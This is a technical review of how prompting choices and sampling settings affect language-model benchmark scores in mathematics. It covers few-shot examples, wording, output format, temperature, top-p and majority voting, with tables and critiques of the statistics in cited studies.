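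Writing out more working does not explain the other gains, since GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo both wrote slightly less with the simple examples and still became more accurate. The figure of 49 tokens for GPT-3.5-turbo with the harder examples would be even more striking, but it may be a mistake. With the same prompt, the model averaged 82 tokens on the training problems, at nearly the same accuracy. The harder examples also made the output of Llama-2-13b, an open model from Meta, about two and a half times as long.

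These results do not separate the effect of the examples from that of written reasoning. The few-shot prompt had a different opening instruction and eight solved problems, each with written steps and the sentence "Let's think step by step". To separate the two effects, Zhang and colleagues would have needed at least two more GSM8K prompts, one with examples that gave only answers and one that asked for steps without examples.

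The gain from harder examples is also difficult to interpret. Compared with the simple examples, the harder ones raised accuracy by 3.8 points for GPT-3.5-turbo, 6.1 for Llama-2-13b and 2.0 for Google's PaLM. But they made the GPT-3.5-turbo prompt about three times as long, so the gain may have come from the additional working rather than the harder problems. Zhang and colleagues list no result for GPT-4 with the harder examples. Longer prompts also cost more. Even the simple examples made each GPT-4 query almost four times as expensive.

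### Newer models often do as well without examples

By 2025, many models no longer gained from worked examples on GSM8K and MATH. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested models with downloadable weights, mainly from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families, on the full test sets. All the prompts asked the model to reason step by step and put its final answer in a box, so the comparison isolated the effect of the examples better than Zhang and colleagues' did. In most cases, eight examples left the accuracy of the stronger models unchanged or lowered it, whether the examples were chosen at random, for their many steps or by one of five other methods.

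In Cheng and colleagues' first GSM8K results, prompts with worked examples scored higher than the zero-shot prompt because of a scoring error. Widely used test programs took the last number in a response as the answer, so they scored the wrong number when a zero-shot response included another number after the boxed answer. After Cheng and colleagues changed the program to read the boxed answer, the zero-shot prompt did best.

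The examples had therefore mainly helped the program find the answers. In a further test, the researchers replaced the questions and solutions in the examples with "xxx" but kept the phrase "So the answer is". The examples still improved the score under the old program, but the benefit disappeared when the researchers replaced that phrase too.

Cheng and colleagues also tried examples with solutions by the stronger models Qwen2.5-Max and DeepSeek-R1. These worked better than the usual examples but seldom beat the zero-shot prompt. Replacing half the words in an example with "XXX" usually made little difference, so the models seem to have made little use of the examples' content.

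Older and weaker models such as Llama 2 7B, the first Qwen 7B and the smallest Llama 3.2 model did become clearly more accurate with examples, even with the corrected scoring. The 2023 gains of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are therefore compatible with the later results. Those gains may also be partly due to the "math solver" instruction, which did not ask for steps.

Worked examples can change which problems a model gets wrong while barely changing its score. Llama 3.1 8B got 183 GSM8K problems wrong without examples and 182 wrong with eight. Only 91 problems were in both groups, so the examples fixed about as many answers as they spoiled.

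In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (August 2026), Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues examined how the style of the examples affects scores on GSM8K. They tested three models from 2024: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mathstral-7B, which Mistral trained specifically for mathematics. Some prompts contained solutions from the GSM8K training set, and others contained correct solutions that the model had written itself. The researchers chose the examples at random, used greedy decoding and averaged the results over ten runs. For prompts with examples, the table shows each model's best result using between 1 and 16 examples.

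| Prompt | Mathstral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem alone | 83.8% | 88.6% | 67.3% |
| Problem and "Let's think step by step" | 86.1% | 90.9% | 81.4% |
| GSM8K's solutions as examples | 74.2% | 87.6% | 80.3% |
| The model's own solutions as examples | 85.5% | 91.6% | 84.4% |

Mathstral's score fell by almost 10 points when the prompt included GSM8K's solutions as examples, but examples in the model's own style removed the loss. Pushkin and colleagues concluded that a model has to adapt to the style and format of human examples, which can interfere with solving the problem. Such examples do little to help a model that already writes good solutions.

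The case against examples is weaker for the other two models, Qwen and Llama. Pushkin and colleagues wrote that Qwen scored no more than 83.4% with GSM8K's solutions as examples, but their results include a score of 87.6%, only one point below its score when given the problem alone. Llama gained 13 points from the same kind of examples. It sometimes stated an answer before working it out. In a problem about mixing two drinks, it began with "16 liters", calculated the correct answer of 15, and then went back to 16. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt helped Llama slightly more than GSM8K's solutions did.

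The researchers also found that the scoring rule could create a false benefit from adding examples. With one GSM8K solution in the prompt, a rule that relied on the "####" format gave Qwen an accuracy of 3.0%, because 96.5% of its answers were in another form. When they asked the model to restate its final answer as a number, the same solutions scored 86.9%. With 16 examples, the two methods gave 81.1% and 84.5%. Adding examples therefore appears to make Qwen far better at mathematics under the first method, but slightly worse under the second.

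*STEM* (2025) reports a similar zero-shot advantage. On GSM8K and MATH, prompts without examples or a request for steps beat few-shot chain-of-thought prompts for models of several sizes. The paper suggests that models may calculate internally when they answer directly. But the models may have written out steps anyway, so the result is weak evidence for internal calculation.

Examples can still help when the problems contain irrelevant information. In *MGSM-Pro* (2026), which uses versions of school word problems in many languages, eight examples raised the accuracy of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B by only 0.8 points on the original problems, but by more than 5 points on problems with irrelevant information. The researchers ran this comparison on only one model because the others often did worse with examples.

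### Small changes of wording

In *Can We Count on LLMs?*, Ball, Chen and Herley (2024) tested how much the wording of a prompt matters by giving GPT-4 simple tasks with one correct answer. In one task, GPT-4 had to count how often "mango" appeared in a random list of mangoes and peaches. The first wording put the question before the list, and the second put it after. With the question first, the researchers also tried the words "airedale" and "aspidistra", and lists in which the word to be counted made up about 70% of the items instead of 50%.

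| Items in list | Question first | List first | Question first, other words | Question first, 70% mangoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89.0% | 96.6% | 91.2% | 70.2% |
| 15 | 61.2% | 88.6% | 53.6% | 31.8% |
| 20 | 48.2% | 76.2% | 29.6% | 30.8% |
| 30 | 12.4% | 43.6% | 7.4% | 19.0% |
| 40 | 12.6% | 21.0% | 7.6% | 17.6% |

Each percentage comes from 500 new lists. For lists of 20 items, moving the question raised accuracy by 28 percentage points, and replacing the fruit with a dog and a plant lowered it by almost 19. A tester might easily assume that the choice of word does not matter, because a person who can count mangoes can also count airedales.

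The numbers in a problem had similar effects. GPT-4 got 80.0% right when it multiplied a four-digit number by a two-digit one, and 69.0% when the two-digit number came first, again with 500 trials each. It found the median of 11 numbers 68.4% of the time when they had two decimal places and 85.0% when they were two-digit whole numbers. Attaching a person's name to each decimal number raised the accuracy for finding the median to 89.6% but lowered the accuracy for sorting from 94.9% to 52.0%.

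Ball and colleagues compare generalizing from one prompt wording to an old mistake in psychology, in which researchers tested people on a few words and drew conclusions about all words. Testing GPT-4 on 500 random lists can show how well it counts with one wording, but the usual margin of error does not include how much scores vary between wordings.

The size of these effects may not carry over to GSM8K. Ball and colleagues used short, direct prompts that did not ask for written steps, and they suspected that counting and sorting are especially difficult for this type of model because every item matters. They also give the temperature as 0.7 in one place and 0.9 in another, so the setting is unclear. The better wording, which put the list first, did not always help GPT-3.5. It raised accuracy from 17.8% to 33.0% for lists of 20 items but lowered it from 61.8% to 55.6% for lists of 15.

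In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) had a language model reword 500 GSM8K problems in many ways, for instance more politely or as a task for an artist. A second model checked that the answer to each problem stayed the same. Eight open models then attempted all the versions step by step at temperature 0. Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 93.4% on the original wording. It solved 99.2% of the problems in at least one version, but only 38.2% in every version.

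Phi-4's 38.2% is the share of problems for which it solved the original and every rewording, of which there were about 20 per problem on average across the study's three benchmarks. It does not mean that any single rewording would have given Phi-4 a score that low. A model with a 95.5% chance of solving each of 21 versions, independently of the others, would solve all of them only 0.955²¹ ≈ 38% of the time. Real errors are not independent, but the example shows how a small chance of failure on each version can lead to a much lower worst-case score.

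Some of the rewordings may also have changed the problem. The rewriting model turned one problem, about the total thickness of four books, into a series of questions, and Phi-4 replied that it had too little information. That reply may have been correct, because the part of the reworded problem that Thakur and colleagues print contains no measurements. They did not compare their automatic checks with human judgement.

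Wording can also change which model looks better. In *FormInv* (2026), nine leading models judged theorems in several equivalent formulations, and two of them swapped rank depending on the kind of paraphrase. Claude Haiku 4.5 was right 86% of the time but gave consistent answers for only half of the theorems. Ariel and colleagues measured how much models gain from a chain of thought. When they reworded the request for a bare answer, the model with the larger gain changed in 13.2% of pairs on GSM8K and 9.3% on MATH-500.

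The effects of wording sometimes cancel out over a whole benchmark. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent*, asked GPT-4o difficult science questions 100 times each, using prompts that began with either "Please" or "I order you". Accuracy on single questions differed by as much as 60 points in either direction, but overall accuracy was about the same. A polite prompt is unlikely to explain a difference between two average scores, at least on that benchmark, but it can make a single example in a paper misleading.

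### The format of the prompt and the answer

A prompt can also specify a format for the answer. Programmers often ask for JSON, a notation with labelled fields that other programs can read. In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) measured how this affects GSM8K scores, using nine variations of each prompt. The snapshot gpt-3.5-turbo-0125 scored 76.0% on average when it answered in ordinary text and 74.7% when the prompt only asked for JSON. When the prompt also prescribed the fields, one for the reasoning and one for the answer, the average fell to 49.3% and the scores varied much more between wordings.

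The pattern differed in other formats. Prescribing the fields lowered the score further in XML (from 60.5% to 45.1%) but raised it slightly in YAML, a notation that uses indented lines (from 71.6% to 73.9%).

Only 0.13% of GPT-3.5's JSON responses on GSM8K had unreadable answers, so these were not the main cause. Tam and colleagues found a clearer explanation in a last-letter task like the one Zhang and colleagues used. With OpenAI's JSON mode, which forces the output to be valid JSON, GPT-3.5 put the answer field before the reasoning field in every response, so the reasoning came too late to help.

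The layout of a prompt can also affect scores. *Does Prompt Formatting Have Any Impact on LLM Performance?* (He, Rungta and colleagues, 2024) compared the same content presented as plain text, Markdown (text with simple marks for headings and lists), JSON or YAML. On MMLU, gpt-3.5-turbo-0613 scored 59.7% with JSON and 50.0% with Markdown, while gpt-4-1106-preview did better with Markdown, scoring 81.2% against 73.9% with JSON. The gap between the two models was therefore about 14 points with JSON and 31 with Markdown. The study did not include mathematical word problems, so the size of the effect could be different on GSM8K.

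Output format still affects some newer models. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) found that the open model Qwen3-8B, which scored 84.0% on MATH-500, lost 9.1 points when asked for JSON and 15.6 when forced to produce valid JSON. Across six open models, the paper attributed most of the loss to the request itself. Claude Haiku 4.5 and two other recent commercial models lost almost nothing when the prompt only asked for a format.

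*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reaches a different conclusion about the cause. On 200 GSM8K problems, asking for JSON had little effect on the scores of three open models, but forcing it lowered scores by between 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B and 25.3 for Llama 3.1 8B. Both studies included Qwen3-8B, so the choice of models cannot fully explain the different conclusions. The problems in MATH-500 are harder than those in GSM8K, and the exact requests also differed.

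The GPT-4o results in *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) are closer to those of Lee and colleagues. On hard MATH problems, GPT-4o scored 56% when it could set out its working freely, 51% in JSON mode and 40% when given detailed instructions to write JSON.

Researchers who need a fixed format can let the model solve the problem in ordinary text and convert the result in a second step. Tam and colleagues found that this gave nearly the same scores as ordinary text for most models, and Lee and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy in the same way.

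## Temperature and top-p when one answer is drawn

Temperature and top-p control how random each choice of token is. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, changing the temperature between 0 and 1 seems to have made little difference to average accuracy, although the evidence on mathematics is limited. Above 1, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell quickly, reaching zero at about 1.6. Some newer reasoning models, however, do worse at temperature 0 than at 0.6.

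All of these results come from scoring single answers. Researchers also raise the temperature to get varied answers for a majority vote.

### How the two settings work

Before each token, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. The program then divides the scores by the temperature T and turns them into probabilities. Renze and Guven (2024), in *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, give the formula, which in slightly different notation is

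pₖ = exp(sₖ / T) / [exp(s₁ / T) + exp(s₂ / T) + …],

where sₖ is the score of token k and pₖ is its probability.

Suppose the model has written "Natalia sold 48/2 =" and only three tokens can follow. The correct token, "24", has a score of 2, "25" has a score of 1 and "96" has a score of 0. At temperature 1, exp(2) ≈ 7.39, exp(1) ≈ 2.72 and exp(0) = 1, which add up to 11.11, so the probability of "24" is 7.39 / 11.11 ≈ 0.67. The table gives the rounded probabilities at three temperatures.

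| Token | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "24" | 2 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| "25" | 1 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| "96" | 0 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.19 |

A low temperature widens the gaps between the scores and favours the top token, while a high temperature narrows the gaps. Neither changes the order of the tokens. The formula is undefined at T = 0, so programs use greedy decoding instead.

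Top-p removes unlikely tokens before the draw. The program keeps the most likely tokens, in order, until their probabilities add up to at least p. It then divides each remaining probability by their total so that they add up to 1. With top-p 0.9 at temperature 1, "24" alone has a probability of only 0.67, but "24" and "25" together have 0.91. The program drops "96", and the probabilities of the other two become about 0.73 and 0.27.

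At temperature 2, "24" and "25" have a combined probability of only 0.81, so the same top-p setting keeps all three tokens. Top-p therefore removes fewer tokens at high temperatures, when unlikely tokens lower accuracy the most.

### How small risks add up over a solution

In a real solution, most tokens are much more certain than in this example. Suppose the right token has a probability of 0.999 at temperature 1, and a single wrong token has the remaining 0.001. Over 100 such tokens, the chance of never drawing the wrong one is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. Over 1,000 tokens it is about 37%.

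Temperature strongly affects this risk. At temperature 0.5, the probability of the wrong token falls to about one in a million, and 100 tokens in a row are almost certain to be right. At temperature 2, that probability rises to about 3%, and the chance that 100 tokens in a row are all right is about 4%.

This calculation is too pessimistic for most real solutions, because many unlikely tokens are harmless, such as "so" in place of "therefore", and some models correct their mistakes. But it still suggests that a higher temperature should hurt long answers more than short ones. *The Communication Bottleneck* (2026) found this pattern in a round-trip test on nested expressions, which is not a mathematics benchmark. As the temperature rose from 0 to 1, Phi-4's accuracy on expressions nested five levels deep fell from 34.6% to 12.7%. On expressions with two levels, it stayed between 53% and 63%.

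### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between 0 and 1

Renze and Guven ran the main experiment on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They built a multiple-choice exam of 1,000 questions by drawing 100 at random from each of ten collections, which covered science, law, medicine, logic, common sense, English and mathematics. A smaller exam had ten questions from each collection. The prompt asked the model to think step by step and included one worked example. The model answered every question ten times at each temperature from 0.0 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1. Renze and Guven kept top-p and the other sampling settings fixed.

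GPT-3.5's accuracy on the large exam, which required 110,000 answers, did not change by a statistically significant amount with temperature (p = 0.403). GPT-4 took only the small exam, and its accuracy did not change significantly either (p = 0.956). None of the seven other models tested on the small exam showed a significant change. Nor did GPT-3.5 when it took the small exam with four other prompts, including one that asked for the answer alone.

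Renze and Guven recommended temperature 0 for solving problems because it makes results easier to reproduce without lowering accuracy. Answers can still vary a little at this setting. The study's data support the advice for GPT-3.5 on exams of this kind, but the support is much weaker for mathematics, especially for GPT-4.

Only two of the ten collections, AQuA-RAT and a set of SAT questions, were mathematical, so GPT-4 answered just 20 mathematics questions. A single question that it always solved at one temperature and never at another would change its mathematics score by 5 points. All the questions were multiple-choice, so a model whose reasoning went wrong could still pick the right option.

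The statistical test was not well suited to finding small effects either. Renze and Guven used the Kruskal–Wallis test, which ranks the results from all temperatures together and checks whether some temperatures rank higher than others. The model answered the same questions at every temperature, but the test treats the results at each temperature as a separate sample, as if they came from different questions. Some questions were much harder than others, and those differences in difficulty can hide a change caused by temperature.

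Suppose, for example, that a model always solves 70 of 100 questions at temperature 0. At temperature 1 it always solves 62, having lost eight and gained none. A test that treats these results as two separate samples gives a p-value of about 0.23, so the drop looks like chance. A test that compares the two results for each question gives a p-value of about 0.008, because all eight changes are in the same direction. Renze and Guven noted that most of their models became slightly less accurate as the temperature rose, though not significantly. A question-by-question comparison might have shown whether this decline was real.

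The same test did find a difference for GPT-3.5 on the 100 SAT mathematics questions (p = 0.019), but not on AQuA-RAT (p = 0.413). Renze and Guven explained that average accuracy on the SAT questions was similar at all temperatures and only the pattern of the answers had changed. At temperature 0, GPT-3.5 usually got a question right all ten times or wrong all ten times, while at higher temperatures it might get the same question right seven times out of ten.

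Such a change can affect a rank-based test even when the average stays the same. For example, a model averages 70% whether it gets the same 70 of 100 questions right every time or gets each of the 100 right seven times out of ten, but the rankings are very different. The SAT result could also be a coincidence, since about 17% of experiments with ten collections would produce at least one p-value of 0.019 or lower by chance. The result is therefore not good evidence that temperature changed GPT-3.5's mathematics score.

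Studies of other models suggest that the multiple-choice format was not the main reason for the stable averages. La Rosa (2026, *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*) tested models with downloadable weights on GSM8K, where the model has to produce the number itself. Qwen2.5-7B scored 93.5% with greedy decoding, 91.5% at temperature 0.7 and 91.7% at 1.0, and Gemma 3 12B scored 92.0%, 91.0% and 90.2%. Ariel and colleagues repeated part of their MATH-500 experiment at temperature 0.7 with five ordinary models. The gain from a chain of thought over a requested direct answer changed by only −0.2 points (95% interval −1.4 to 1.0). This evidence is indirect, because the gain would also stay the same if both scores fell equally.

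If two papers report GPT-3.5 scores ten points apart, and both used a temperature between 0 and 1, the temperature is unlikely to be the main cause. It might explain a gap of two or three points, because none of these experiments on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 could rule out an effect of that size on mathematics scores.

### Above temperature 1

Renze and Guven also tested GPT-3.5 at higher temperatures on the small exam. Above 1.0, its text quickly became incoherent and its accuracy fell, reaching zero at about 1.6. Someone guessing on a multiple-choice exam would usually get a fifth or a quarter of the questions right, so a score of zero means that GPT-3.5 was no longer giving readable answers.

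La Rosa found a similar collapse on GSM8K, but at different temperatures for different models. The models answered the first 50 test problems three times at each temperature, without worked examples and without top-p. The table shows the accuracy of the three models that La Rosa tested up to a temperature of 2.0.

| Model | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77.3% | 80.0% | 47.3% | 9.3% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
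| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.7% | 87.3% | 88.7% | 68.7% | 22.7% | 2.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 92.0% | 91.3% | 88.7% | 77.3% | 49.3% | 8.0% |

With only 50 problems, a change of a few points could be chance, but Llama's loss of 30 points between temperatures 0.7 and 1.3 is far too large for that (95% interval 21 to 39). La Rosa calculated this interval by resampling whole problems and comparing each problem's results at the two temperatures, which avoids the weakness in Renze and Guven's test. Of the thirteen models in the study, only Llama 3.1 8B and the smaller Llama 3.2 3B lost more than 12 points on GSM8K over this range.

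The lost points came mostly from broken text, and the completed solutions were still good. At temperature 1.3, about half of Llama's GSM8K responses ran to the length limit. In a sample of such responses from GSM8K and a second benchmark, another model labelled all of Llama's as garbled. When Llama finished with the final sentence that the prompt asked for, it was right 98.5% of the time, compared with 95.5% for greedy decoding on the same problems. The size of the loss also depended on training. Hermes 3, which has the same base model as Llama 3.1 8B but different further training, lost only 12 points.

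Researchers often add top-p to prevent this kind of collapse, but it does not help enough at very high temperatures. *Top-H Decoding* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues, 2025) reports accuracy on GSM8K with eight worked examples and top-p 0.9. As the temperature rose from 1 to 2, accuracy fell from 67.93% to 2.65% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 71.27% to 9.10% for Qwen2.5-3B and from 81.35% to 7.73% for Phi-3-Mini. The paper's method, top-H, limits how random the choice among the remaining tokens can be, instead of keeping a fixed share of the probability. With top-H at temperature 2, the same models scored 39.35%, 55.57% and 60.20%, respectively.

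In *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*, Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) explain the failure by counting how many tokens each rule keeps. Top-p 0.9 typically kept 2 tokens at temperature 1 and about 90,000 at temperature 2.

Suppose, for example, that the right token has a probability of 99.9% at temperature 1, and 100,000 other tokens share the remaining 0.1% equally. Top-p 0.9 keeps only the right token. Raising the temperature to 2 is equivalent to taking the square root of every probability and rescaling the results. Each wrong token is still very unlikely, but together they have about 91% of the probability. To reach a total of 0.9, top-p must keep about 89,000 of them.

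The order in which a program applies temperature and top-p can also affect the score. Applying top-p first removes unlikely tokens before the temperature can make them more likely. In La Rosa's GSM8K tests of Llama at temperature 1.3, accuracy averaged over several levels of compression was 44.2% without top-p, 63.8% with top-p 0.95 after the temperature step, and 73.0% with top-p before it. According to Roush and colleagues, several widely used programs apply temperature first by default, while llama.cpp applies it last. The same settings can therefore give different scores in different programs.

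The order hardly matters at ordinary temperatures. In La Rosa's main comparison, changing it at 0.7 or 1.0 moved accuracy by at most 4 points. For models that were still accurate at those temperatures, neither top-p nor the other methods did better than sampling from all the tokens.

### Reasoning models and low temperatures

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, found much larger effects than Renze and Guven, even at temperatures between 0 and 1. Their results come from a narrow group of nine small reasoning models, which write long solutions before they answer. Three had 7 billion parameters and six had 1.5 billion. The six were DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, which DeepSeek trained on solutions by its much larger DeepSeek-R1, and five models that other groups made by training the 1.5B model further.

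The researchers used 30 competition problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), 40 from the 2023 AMC, and the 500 in MATH-500. Varying the temperature from 0 to 1 with top-p fixed at 0.9 changed a model's accuracy by up to 15 percentage points, and varying top-p from 0 to 1 with the temperature fixed at 0.8 changed it by up to 8 points. Higher values of either setting generally gave better scores, though higher temperatures also made them less stable.

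Chance had a large influence on scores on the two small benchmarks, where one problem is worth 3.3 or 2.5 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran each model 20 times with the same settings but a different random seed, the number that starts the program's sequence of random choices. They reported standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between runs. If answers are independent, the standard deviation on AIME's 30 problems cannot exceed about 9.1 points, so 15 is too high for that benchmark. The largest standard deviation in their final AIME 2024 results, which also cover other models, is 8.9. The 15 points may be the gap between the best and worst runs.

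In those final results, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B scores 28.7% on AIME 2024, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points, and 84.9% on MATH-500, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. A single AIME run could easily score 24% or 33%.

To reduce this noise, the researchers averaged ten runs at each setting on AIME and the AMC, and three on MATH-500. If single runs have a standard deviation of 5 points, the average of ten runs has a standard deviation of about 1.6 points. The highest and lowest of eleven such averages would typically differ by about 5 points even if temperature had no effect. A swing of 15 points is much larger than that. The 8-point swing for top-p is less convincing because it is the largest among 27 combinations of model and benchmark.

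Part of the temperature effect probably comes from loops, in which a model repeats the same text until it reaches the length limit. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) drew 20 responses to each AIME problem from 2024 and 2025 at six temperatures. They counted a response as looping if it repeated a sequence of 30 tokens at least 20 times. At low temperature, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B looped in 76% of responses and the 32-billion-parameter version in 37%. Loops became rarer as the temperature rose.

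In one example, the small model OpenThinker3-1.5B had to arrange the letters A to L into six two-letter words. It counted the possible arrangements correctly but then repeated the rule for ordering the letters in a word and never reached an answer.

Pipis and colleagues suggest that a model can fall into a loop when it has not learned the next useful step well. Suppose the training solutions take the right next step 70% of the time and restate a known fact the other 30%. A small model that cannot distinguish the right step from four similar ones divides the 70% equally among all five, giving each a probability of 14%. Restating the fact, at 30%, is then the most likely single choice. Greedy decoding picks it, and may well pick it again when the same situation returns.

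At temperature 1, the same model tries one of the five steps 70% of the time, so it can move on, but it picks the right step only 14% of the time. This fits another of their findings, that small models rarely looped at higher temperatures but still wrote longer solutions than the large models they had learned from.

Other studies also found higher scores above temperature 0. In *Beyond Sharpening* (2026), DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B scored 61.7% with greedy decoding and 73.3% at temperature 0.6. In *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026), raising the temperature from 0 to 0.6 improved the accuracy of a heavily compressed Qwen3-32B from 60.6% to 65.0% and cut the share of looping responses from 28.8% to 18.0%. The same change did not help a compressed Qwen3-8B, which stayed at 16–17% because almost all its responses looped or reached the length limit at both settings.

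Too much randomness also lowers these models' accuracy. Roush and colleagues gave six reasoning models 123 recent problems from AIME and HMMT, a student tournament. With top-p 0.95, average accuracy fell from 42.4% at temperature 0.6 to 37.5% at 1.0 and 27.4% at 1.3. Greedy decoding scored 30.6%, and at least half of its solutions ended in a loop.

This helps explain why Renze and Guven saw so little change. Their models wrote ordinary step-by-step answers to multiple-choice questions, which left little room for loops. Hochlehnert and colleagues allowed more than 32,000 tokens for each solution and tested small models of a type that often loops. Pipis and colleagues found little looping in several ordinary chat models, so the type of model probably matters as well as the length of the answer.

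The two studies also summarized their results differently. Renze and Guven tested for a consistent difference across up to 1,000 questions, while Hochlehnert and colleagues reported the largest swing they found, partly on benchmarks of 30 or 40 problems. Both findings can be true, and neither shows how GPT-4 would have behaved on long competition problems.

### Choosing the settings today

Advice on temperature now depends on the type of model. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) reports that developers of reasoning models usually suggest values between 0.6 and 1 to avoid loops. Published tests have not used a standard temperature, and Hochlehnert and colleagues list models whose developers measured AIME scores at 0, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.7.

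Default temperatures also differ, so leaving the setting alone does not solve the problem. In July 2026, La Rosa found defaults of 0.6 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.8 for llama.cpp and 1.0 in the API documentation of OpenAI and Anthropic.

Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend finding the best temperature and top-p for each model and then keeping them fixed across benchmarks. This avoids penalizing a model that loops at temperature 0. But researchers should choose the settings on separate problems, because in the AIME example above, picking the best of eleven temperatures on the test would add about 2.5 points by luck.

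Users cannot always change the temperature. Anyone who runs a model with downloadable weights can set it freely, as Roush and colleagues did with recent Qwen and Gemma models and OpenAI's gpt-oss. The commercial model GPT-6 Astra does not let users set it, so researchers cannot repeat Renze and Guven's experiment on that model. Other services do accept a temperature for a reasoning model. Salah and Muneer set it for xAI's Grok-4.1 through OpenRouter, which gives access to models from many companies (*Temperature-Dependent Performance of Prompting Strategies in Extended Reasoning Large Language Models*, 2026).

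Salah and Muneer tested Grok-4.1 on 39 problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. They drew one answer to each problem for every combination of two prompts, reasoning on or off, and four temperatures, which gave 156 answers per temperature.

| Temperature | Correct, reasoning on (of 78) | Correct, reasoning off (of 78) | Total correct (of 156) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 42 | 7 | 49 |
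| 0.4 | 44 | 6 | 50 |
| 0.7 | 43 | 7 | 50 |
| 1.0 | 43 | 3 | 46 |

They concluded that reasoning becomes more valuable at high temperature, because it multiplied accuracy by 6.0 at temperature 0 and by 14.3 at temperature 1. But the model with reasoning solved almost the same number of problems at both temperatures (42 and 43). The ratio rose because the model without reasoning solved three problems instead of seven, and a difference of four answers is too small to support a general rule. They also advised using a temperature of 0.4 to 0.7 with a plain prompt, but that combination solved only two more of the 39 problems than the same prompt at temperature 0 (23 compared with 21).

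The number of correct answers differs by at most four, or 2.6 percentage points, across the four temperatures. The marking method made a bigger difference, as accuracy rose from 22–24% under the automatic program to 29–32% when Salah and Muneer checked all the answers by hand. This was mainly because the program had misread formulas or rejected correct answers written in another form.

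## Drawing several answers and taking a vote

A majority vote over 40 answers raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy on GSM8K from 75.8% to 85.7%, but GPT-4's only from 87.7% to 89.3%. Li, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Escape Sky-high Cost*, compared each vote with a single answer from greedy decoding. Voting narrowed GPT-4's lead from 11.9 points to 3.6.

### How a vote works

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced the method under the name self-consistency. It has three steps:

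1. They prompted the model with the eight worked examples that Wei and colleagues had written, so that it wrote out its steps.
2. Instead of using greedy decoding, they drew 40 solutions to each problem at a temperature of 0.5 or 0.7, depending on the model.
3. They took the final answer from each solution, ignored the working, and kept the most frequent answer. It did not need more than half of the votes.

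In one problem, Henry stops twice on a 60-mile bike trip, first after 20 miles and then 15 miles before the end. The question is how far he rode between the stops. With greedy decoding, PaLM subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. One sampled solution calculated 60 − 20 − 15 = 25. Another placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20, which also gives 25. Wang and colleagues expected correct solutions to agree more often than wrong ones, because different correct methods lead to the same number.

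On GSM8K, the vote raised PaLM's accuracy from 56.5% to 74.4%, code-davinci-002's from 60.1% to 78.0% and LaMDA's from 17.1% to 27.7%. These are averages over ten runs of 40 draws each. Most of the gain usually came from the first five or ten draws.

Shuffling the worked examples 40 times and taking a vote over the greedy answers worked less well, with LaMDA scoring only 19.2%. Giving more weight to solutions to which PaLM assigned a higher probability did not help either (74.1%).

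### When the right answer wins

Suppose a problem has only two possible answers, and a model gives the right one 60% of the time. In a vote over five independent draws, the right answer wins if it comes up three, four or five times. The probability is

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 ≈ 0.68.

The 10 is the number of ways to choose which three of the five draws are right, and the 5 is the number of ways to choose four. For a second problem, which the model gets right only 40% of the time, the same calculation gives about 0.32. Voting therefore raises accuracy on the first problem but lowers it on the second. With 41 draws, the vote is right about 90% of the time on the first problem and about 10% of the time on the second.

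More draws can therefore lower a benchmark score. Suppose a model solves half of the problems 85% of the time and the other half 40% of the time. Its accuracy is 62.5% with one draw and 64.6% with a vote of three, but about 55% with a vote of 41. *Are More LM Calls All You Need?* (Chen, Davis and colleagues, 2024) reports this rise and fall both in simulations with the same two probabilities and in tests where gpt-3.5-turbo-0125 checked factual claims. On one claim, the model chose the right verdict 34% of the time and a particular wrong one 56% of the time, so a large vote would almost always be wrong.

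A vote is more likely to pick the right answer when the wrong answers are scattered. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and six different wrong answers 10% of the time each, a vote over five draws is right about 60% of the time, with ties broken at random. If the wrong draws all agreed, the vote would be right only 32% of the time. GSM8K and MATH problems have many possible wrong answers, so a vote can help even when the model is usually wrong.

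Voting doesn't correct errors that a model repeats every time. If a model always solves the same 60% of the problems and makes the same mistakes on the rest, it scores 60% with or without a vote. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports such errors on a US law school admission test. A vote of five raised GPT-5's accuracy on 1,037 questions from 97.3% to 99.0%, but when a vote failed, all five draws had typically chosen the same wrong answer.

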